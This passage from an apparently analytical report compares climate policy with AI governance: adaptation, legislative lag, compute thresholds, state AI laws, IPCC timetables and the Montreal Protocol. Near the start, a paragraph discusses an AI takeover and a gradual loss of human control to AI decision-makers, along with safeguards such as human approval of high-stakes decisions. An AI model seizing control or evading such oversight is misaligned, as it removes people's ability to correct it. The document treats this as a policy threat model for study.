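### Where mitigation and adaptation overlap

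One part of the climate division carries over to AI almost unchanged. The people who have to adapt are often not those who caused the danger. A few companies train frontier models, but hospitals, water companies and unpaid programmers have to repair the software. Anthropic scans open-source projects free of charge, but Stenberg still had to check the reports himself. Developers could give maintainers money for the repairs, as UNEP's researchers want rich countries to do for poor ones. KIberblick's own small project suggests that checking reports carefully before sending them also helps. Its staff verified and reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

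With AI, the difference between when mitigation and adaptation take effect mostly disappears. Emissions cuts can give a coastal city more time to adapt, but they must be worldwide and last for years to make much difference. One AI company can delay a model by nine weeks, which may be a large part of the time defenders get. Bernardi and colleagues class staged release as a capability-modifying measure, yet they recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. A company's pause in training can also help, if defenders use the time.

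Mitigation can also hinder adaptation in AI policy, a conflict that is much weaker in climate policy. A city doesn't need more carbon dioxide to build a sea wall, but a security team may need a powerful AI model to find flaws before an attacker does. A rule that keeps such a model from everyone slows down both the team and the attacker. Bernardi and colleagues want defenders to use frontier models against attackers who have only the older, widely available ones. This requires giving some people access before others, as in Project Glasswing, and somebody has to choose them. Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers in October. A small hospital without special access would still have weaker tools than a large bank with it.

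More powerful models won't help much if they only find more flaws. In Glasswing, a model that could check its own reports and write repairs that maintainers trust would be more useful than one that found twice as many possible flaws.

For some harms, adaptation may not work at all. Toner does not extend the argument about buffers to an AI takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing AI systems that decide badly. But those measures work only while people still have the power to enforce them, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms become permanent if they go unchecked even temporarily.

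Adaptation usually improves after failures. A town raises its flood barrier after the sea comes over it, and a bank changes its procedures after a theft. If a sudden loss of control over AI were irreversible, nobody could use what they had learned from it, so protection would have to come from mitigation.

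## Why national laws come late

Laws that restrict dangerous AI models have come late, as laws that cut emissions did, but for a different reason. Politicians put off or repeal climate laws because these laws cost voters money now and mostly prevent harm that would come after those politicians have left office. AI laws come late because the technology changes while legislators are still drafting them. This suggests making climate laws hard to change and AI laws easy to change.

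### Why climate laws are easy to postpone

The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If a president ended all of these emissions on the first day of a four-year term, the planet would be only about 0.009 °C cooler at the end of the term than it would otherwise have been. Preventing about 0.09 °C of warming would take forty years without American emissions, or ten presidential terms.

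A climate policy has most of its effect only if later governments keep it. A company choosing between a gas plant and a wind farm has to guess who will win the next few elections, so the possibility of repeal weakens a policy even while it is in force.

The United States has reversed course on climate many times:

| Commitment | How the United States made it | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Senate approval by 92 votes to 0, 1992 | Exit takes effect in February 2027 |
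| Kyoto Protocol | President's signature, 1998 | Next president rejected it in 2001 |
| Endangerment finding | Decision by a federal agency, 2009 | Same agency repealed it in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | President's decision, 2016 | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Law passed by Congress, 2022 | Congress ended many of its tax credits early in 2025 |

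Donald Trump ordered the United States' second exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. A year later he announced that the country would also leave the agreement's parent convention, which no other country has left. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that an 18-member House delegation argued for renewed cooperation at the November climate conference, but the visit did not change the country's status.

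The United States may find it harder to rejoin the UN climate convention than to leave it. A country must belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement, and the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority. No court has decided whether rejoining would require a new Senate vote. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, told Carbon Brief that there is a very strong case for letting a future president rejoin based on the 1992 vote. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the Senate would have to vote again and sees "no way back now".

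The endangerment finding matters more for emissions inside the United States. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Daly (2026), in *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*, calls the finding the legal basis of nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act, the country's main air pollution law. On 12 February 2026 the agency repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks.

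EPA's repeal did not challenge the science (Guillén and Chemnick 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). According to the agency's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to protect the global climate. Environmental and health groups have sued over how the agency carried out the repeal (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

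The agency also argues that its vehicle rules were futile because they could have no material effect on the climate. American road vehicles emit roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, they add about 0.02 °C of warming over 30 years, which is small but as much as the whole world now causes in a year. Almost any single national policy looks futile by this standard, and if every government accepted the argument, none would act.

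These reversals have already affected forecasts. The Associated Press's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026) reports that UN experts now expect a hotter world than they did a year ago, and that the United States is a large part of the reason.

### How Britain tries to bind later governments

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 makes reversals harder. It sets a long-term target, now net zero emissions by 2050, and divides the path to it into five-year carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions. The government has to set each budget about 12 years before it begins. MPs therefore vote on limits that will bind governments at least two elections later, so even those who think only about the next election have little reason to oppose a strict limit.

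The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on whether the government is keeping to it. Campaigners can use the Act in court. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's plan for meeting the budgets was unlawful, partly because it lacked detail, and in 2024 the court rejected the replacement. The government published its current plan in October 2025, according to the Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework*.

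Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, though the 2008 recession and the pandemic helped. Emissions are now half their 1990 level, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers. Zemo Partnership's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026) says the country is on track to meet the fourth and fifth budgets, which run to 2032.

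After that the plans are less detailed. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) warns that the government expects to meet the sixth budget partly by rapidly increasing removals of carbon dioxide from the air, but has not explained in detail how. Carbon Brief reports that the government has no plan for 17% of the cuts needed for Britain's 2030 target. Voting for a distant limit is easier than making the changes needed to meet it, such as replacing boilers.

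In June 2026 the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, by a comfortable majority. Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'* that the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. Nearly every MP had supported the Climate Change Act in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

A simple majority in Parliament could repeal the Climate Change Act, because no British parliament can bind the next. The Act can only make a reversal slow and public. An American president can leave the Paris Agreement by sending a letter, whereas a British prime minister would have to pass a bill to repeal the Act. It has survived 18 years and two changes of governing party, but the main parties agreed with it for most of that time, and a government that wanted to abolish it would be its hardest test.

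### An AI law that ChatGPT overtook

Legislative lag is the delay between a change in technology and a law that addresses it. The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example in AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

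ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the draft. They spent much of the next year arguing over rules for the models behind it. By the time each part of the law applied, AI had changed again. The table uses METR's time horizons for software tasks, rounded because METR has revised them:

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Time horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|
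| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | About 10 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | About 5 minutes |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | 10 to 20 minutes |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | About 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | About 2 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of these models | Probably over 16 hours |
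| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses apply | 4 to 12 working weeks, if trends continue |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for AI in products such as medical devices apply | 8 to 57 working weeks, if trends continue |

GPT-3, the best model of April 2021, could write a plausible paragraph but rarely a working program of any length. By August 2026 the public could use Claude Fable 5, which had changed Stripe's very large codebase in a day. The forecasts in the last two rows start from the one-week horizon of November 2026 and extend it at METR's older and newer rates of growth.

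The speed of AI explains only part of the delay. The high-risk rules were the core of the 2021 proposal, yet they will apply more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and in 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed on new dates. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In this respect the delay resembles climate policy, because businesses would have paid the costs at once and job applicants would have benefited later.

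Other governments have been faster. China's binding interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect a broader AI law to replace the interim rules. Chinese agencies could issue these rules without the negotiations the EU holds between its parliament and 27 national governments, so some of Europe's lag comes from how it makes laws. Those negotiations also give the people affected a chance to object, which a faster procedure may not.

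### Three American states

American states have passed narrower laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days and to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so political disagreement caused much of California's delay.

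New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028, about a year and a half later. If METR's trends hold, time horizons will grow between sixfold and thirtyfold in that time.

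These laws may still go out of date more slowly than the AI Act, because each developer writes its own framework and can revise it for a new model without waiting for the legislature. However, this also means that developers largely choose the standards they have to meet. Audits can help by letting outsiders check whether a company keeps its published promises, but a company can pass that check even if its promises are weak.

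### When training compute is the wrong thing to measure

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the same mismatch. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its main example is deciding which models need stricter rules by their training compute, the number of calculations used to train them.

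Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has to test it and report serious incidents. California set its threshold at 10²⁶. Such a threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is.

But developers have since found another way to improve models, called inference-time scaling, in which a finished model does more calculation while it answers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the European threshold, and then lets it use a hundred times as much computing on each hard question. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training compute is the same.

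Better training methods weaken the threshold too. The 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks estimated that training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations to train at the end of 2023 would need only about 6 × 10²³ three years later, which is below the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues are right to say only that new methods "may challenge" compute thresholds, because the most capable models still tend to use the most training compute. A threshold therefore remains a reasonable first filter, but it is unreliable for smaller models that have caught up with last year's best.

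The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and warns that governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* similarly warns that the AI Act, which took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, may tie European institutions to a path that AI does not follow.

### Delegated powers, review clauses and expiry dates

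Legislators can reduce the lag by delegating the details. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add to the list of high-risk uses, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within a few months. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. Kolt and colleagues list other ways to update the regulatory system without amending the Act, including technical standards and a code of practice for general-purpose models. Experts drafted that code in about ten months.

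However, an agency that can decide quickly can also reverse itself quickly. The endangerment finding was a delegated decision, and its repeal took about a year from the first formal recommendation. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies apply old laws to new problems. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An American AI law would therefore have to delegate powers explicitly.

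A review clause is weaker because legislators can ignore the advice it produces. From 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, including its compute threshold, which puts an outdated definition on the legislature's agenda. Kolt and colleagues note that existing frameworks do not specify what evidence should lead to a change. They don't consider this a serious defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. Rules triggered by capability milestones, by contrast, depend on specifying that evidence in advance.

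An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, since it lapses if they do nothing. It may also persuade sceptics to accept a rule they would reject if it were permanent. But it is dangerous when a legislature is deadlocked. The US Congress let a tax credit for wind power expire in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and in the year after each expiry builders installed over 70% less new capacity than in the year before. An AI safety law could lapse in the same way just as models became more dangerous.

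### Which parts of a law should be hard to change

A law can be firm in some parts and flexible in others, so it is only partly right that climate and AI need opposite remedies. Britain's Climate Change Act fixes the duty to cut emissions but leaves each government to decide how. In 2019, ministers tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero without passing a new Act. An AI law could likewise fix the duty to test models, report incidents and admit inspectors, and let an agency update the tests and thresholds.

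AI rules also need protection from reversal. Biden's order on AI was flexible because it gave agencies wide discretion, but Trump revoked it. In December 2025, he also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that expects a rule to disappear has as little reason to prepare for it as a power company that expects a climate law to be repealed.

Climate and AI rules still differ in how long their details should last. The owner of a power plant plans for 40 years and benefits from knowing the emissions limits far in advance. AI developers replace their models within months, so a technical rule fixed for a decade would give them little useful certainty and probably stop fitting the technology.

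AI's speed might also weaken the first cause of delay. If serious harm from AI is forecast within two years, a minister may still be in office when it comes, and would have a personal reason to prevent it. But the minister has to believe the forecast, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

The hardest problem is that anyone who can update rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. Britain partly guards against this by requiring ministers to seek the Climate Change Committee's advice before they change a carbon budget. An AI law could let an agency tighten a threshold within weeks but make it publish independent advice before loosening one. That would make it harder for a new government to dismantle the rules quietly, though it would also keep some restrictions in place after better defences had made them unnecessary.

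## Which international climate arrangements depend on slow change

International climate arrangements run on even longer timetables than most national laws. Governments meet once a year, renew their pledges every five years and receive a full scientific assessment every five to seven. These intervals are tolerable while the planet warms by about 0.027 °C a year, because problems get only slightly worse between meetings. AI can change a great deal over the same intervals. Some of the arrangements would suit AI if they ran faster, and a few hardly depend on speed.

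### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review thousands of papers in three working groups, which cover climate science, the impacts of warming, and ways to cut emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes the process. Experts review the first draft of each group's report, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last. Delegates then approve a summary of each report line by line, and a fourth report combines the three groups' reports.

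The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The longest gap, nine years, was partly due to the pandemic.

A climate report that takes a long time to produce is still useful because the physics doesn't change and scientists' estimates of it change little. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.2 to 0.7 °C. In 2021 its likely range was 0.27 to 0.63 °C, with almost the same midpoint. A government still using the old figures in 2020 would have made much the same plans as it would have with the new ones. Governments take time to approve a report's summary, but a country that has approved it can't easily dispute it in later negotiations. According to Carbon Brief, the 2013 and 2014 reports helped shape the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.

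Measurements in IPCC reports go out of date before the next report is published. The 2021 report put human-caused warming at 1.07 °C, averaged over the 2010s, and by 2025 it had reached 1.37 °C. Forster and colleagues publish climate indicators every year partly to fill the gaps between reports.

### The dispute over 2028

Since 2024, governments have argued about when the next three working-group reports should appear. The dispute concerns the global stocktake, in which countries assess every five years whether they are collectively on track to meet the Paris Agreement's goals. The first stocktake ended in 2023 and the second is due to end in late 2028.

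Small island states and many developed countries want all three reports in time for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want at least one to come later. They argue that a tight schedule with overlapping reviews would shut out developing countries with few experts. An observer quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) thought these countries had some genuine concerns, but noted that many states with even less capacity did not object to the timing.

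In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options. All four would deliver the climate science report by May 2028, but the report on cutting emissions could appear anywhere from September 2028 to July 2029. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the global stocktake only if governments agreed on a timetable by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). The stocktake will therefore probably lack some of the evidence it needs.

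Bomzan recounts that in 2017 the IPCC considered three ways to fit its assessments to the five-year stocktake: writing them every five years, writing them every ten years with an update halfway, or keeping a seven-year cycle and adding special reports. The group that studied these options could not agree on one. An assessment process that can't easily fit a five-year cycle is a poor model for assessing AI unless its procedures change.

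### From evidence to a national target

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new pledges about two years after each stocktake, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Scientific evidence takes a long time to affect what countries do. The IPCC's last climate science report, published in 2021, informed the 2023 stocktake, which informed the pledges due in 2025. Most of those pledges set targets for 2035, 14 years after the report.

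Setting climate pledges years ahead works because a tonne of carbon dioxide will have about the same effect in 2035 as it had in 2021, and because power companies need long notice anyway. Even so, the pledges have been late and inadequate. Only about a dozen countries met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. Later that year, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the planet would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century even if every country kept its pledge.

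In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Palacio proposes a similar system for AI. Countries would make commitments, review them regularly and strengthen them over time. Palacio would add independent testing and verification, as in nuclear agreements, because the United States and China don't trust each other. The proposal also covers incident reports and the protection of model weights, and political bodies would impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

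Palacio doesn't say how often countries would renew their commitments, but the interval matters a great deal. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's estimates, they would grow about 380-fold in five years. A five-year pledge written for one generation of models would have little relevance to the last models it covered.

AI companies already make a faster kind of pledge in their safety frameworks, which they can revise for each new model. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Countries could hold their reviews when AI systems reach a specified capability, instead of at fixed intervals.

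### A year's wait for each objection

The yearly climate conferences work by consensus because countries have never agreed on voting rules. If they can't settle an item, it normally goes onto the next session's agenda.

In November 2026, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, became the longest conference in the history of the talks, but its main agreement failed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for pushing developing countries further than they would go. They also report that countries could not agree on guidance for the next pledges or on how to improve decision-making in the talks, so both items will have to wait for the next session.

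No single delay in climate negotiations is a disaster, although the conferences have been accumulating delays for three decades. A year's delay matters much more in AI. At the rates METR has measured, the time horizons of AI models grow between threefold and tenfold in a year, so when negotiators return to a text, it may describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

Countries at a conference can also act without consensus. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of the energy people use from electricity by 2035. A smaller group could also act on AI, but without the United States or China it would leave out most of the companies that train frontier models.

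### Goals for the end of the century

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue a limit of 1.5 °C. Because warming depends on cumulative emissions, scientists can convert each limit into a total amount of carbon dioxide that can be emitted, and a government can use that amount to set a date for reaching net zero.

Checking these goals also depends on slow change. Scientists usually judge warming by a 20-year average so that one hot year doesn't count as a failure. Waiting for the full average would delay confirmation that warming had passed 1.5 °C by about ten years. Yearly estimates of human-caused warming avoid most of that delay.

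The goals have not kept warming within the limits. Human-caused warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030, only 15 years after governments adopted that goal. But the figure still means what it did in 2015, so campaigners and courts can use it to judge a policy.

A numerical limit for AI could go out of date long before 2050, as the EU's limit on training compute has already begun to do. A goal such as "no company loses control of a model" would not go out of date, but nobody can measure how close the world is to missing it. AI lacks the link between a measurable cause and a measurable result that makes a distant temperature goal useful.

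### Twelve models between two reports

AI has no counterpart to the stocktake, but it has scientific reports and meetings. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

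More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The report takes one year, rather than the six needed for an IPCC assessment, partly because governments comment on the text but don't have to approve it. But a government can more easily ignore a report it never approved. The nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

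Even a yearly report falls behind. Between the two editions, three developers released at least 12 major models, or about one a month. This count leaves out smaller and specialised versions:

| Developer | Models released between the two reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 5 |

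The time horizon of the best models rose from about 40 minutes to about five hours over the same period. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the second report and more than doubled the time horizon again.

The experts responded by publishing shorter updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that policymakers needed timely evidence between full editions. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. That update appeared in October 2025, more than eight months after the full report, and a second followed in November. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes the second as an overview of how companies manage risk. The two updates helped, but came close together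 near the end of the year. By October, seven of the 12 models had already been released, and an eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had come out only weeks earlier.

The United Nations times its AI panel's reports to its yearly Global Dialogue. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. This schedule avoids the IPCC's problem of finishing a report too late for the meeting it is meant for, although governments had only five days to read the first one. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects, which it may need because at least four major models have appeared since the Geneva meeting: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

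The AI summits, which Perlo compared with the climate conferences, have become less frequent while AI progress has sped up. Six months passed between Bletchley Park (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024), nine months between Seoul and Paris (February 2025), and a year between Paris and the summit in India (February 2026). No treaty fixes the dates, so governments could meet sooner after a serious incident, but the summits have no power to bind anyone.

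### A proposal for reports every six months

*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, June 2026) proposes an Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence that would publish an assessment perhaps every six months. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI, wants the United Nations to sponsor the panel. It would develop shared tests and common definitions of dangerous capabilities, and have a formal channel to policymakers.

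Six months is a sensible interval between reports. At METR's fastest recent rate, time horizons would grow about threefold in that time instead of tenfold. But Chatonsky wants to model the panel on the IPCC and also insulate it from any single government, and these aims conflict. The IPCC works by consensus, and a handful of countries have blocked its timetable for nearly three years. An AI panel could meet a six-month deadline only if its scientists had the final say over the text, as the International AI Safety Report's writers do.

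Reporting much faster than that would lead to more mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the excitement in January 2026 over Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents. Security researchers then found that people had directed much of what the agents did. An assessment written in the first week might have described Moltbook as a breakthrough in AI autonomy. Companies can report a dangerous incident within days, but scientists need longer to interpret it.

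### How countries tightened the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that countries can negotiate quickly and then strengthen their agreements. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments began formal negotiations in December 1986 and finished in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the loss.

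The first version of the treaty was too weak to save the ozone layer, because it asked industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. But it also required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. When a review shows that a limit is too loose, countries can tighten it through a procedure called adjustment:

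1. A country proposes the new limit at least six months before a meeting of the members.
2. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries that vote.
3. The United Nations notifies every member of the decision.
4. Six months later the new limit binds them all, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

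In 1990 countries used this adjustment procedure to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996, and that change took effect ten months later. Adding a new chemical to the treaty, however, requires an amendment instead of an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, but the amendment did not take effect until 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

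The Montreal Protocol was fast by diplomatic standards, but it also benefited from slow change. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until around 2066, so countries had time to correct a weak first version. An adjustment to the treaty takes about a year from proposal to legal force. For AI, that is as slow as waiting for the next yearly conference. An AI treaty could cut the two six-month periods that make up that year to one month each, but small governments would then have the same complaint about rushed reviews that India and Kenya make at the IPCC.

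AI also lacks several conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Inspectors could count tonnes of each listed chemical, but there is no agreed unit for a dangerous capability. The dangers from AI are often new, so a treaty that listed particular models would need constant amendments. A treaty would instead have to cover any model that reached a set capability and let countries adjust the tests. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but the same ability that lets an AI model repair software also lets it attack software. The United States pushed for strong ozone controls, whereas it and China now see AI as a race.

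An AI treaty, like the Montreal Protocol, would have few companies to supervise, because a small number of companies train frontier models, just as a small number made most of the world's CFCs. Trade restrictions also gave countries a reason to join the protocol, and limits on the sale of advanced chips might do the same for an AI treaty.

The table sorts the main features of these arrangements by how much they depend on speed:

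| Feature | Dependence on speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval of reports by governments | Needs slow change | The findings must stay valid through years of review |
| Consensus at yearly conferences | Needs slow change | One objection can cost a year |
| Pledges renewed every five years | Needs slow change | A pledge must still fit the problem when it ends |
| Numerical goals decades ahead | Needs slow change | The link between cause and result must stay the same |
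| Scientific assessment | Could be sped up | Scientists can publish every six months if governments don't have to approve the text |
| Global stocktake | Could be sped up | Countries could hold a review whenever AI reaches a set capability |
| Adjustment of existing limits | Could be sped up | Countries could shorten the notice periods |
| Majority voting when consensus fails | Works at any speed | A few countries can't block a decision |
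| Agreements among smaller groups | Works at any speed | Members don't have to wait for the rest |
| Trade measures against countries that stay out | Works at any speed | They give countries a reason to join whenever the treaty begins |
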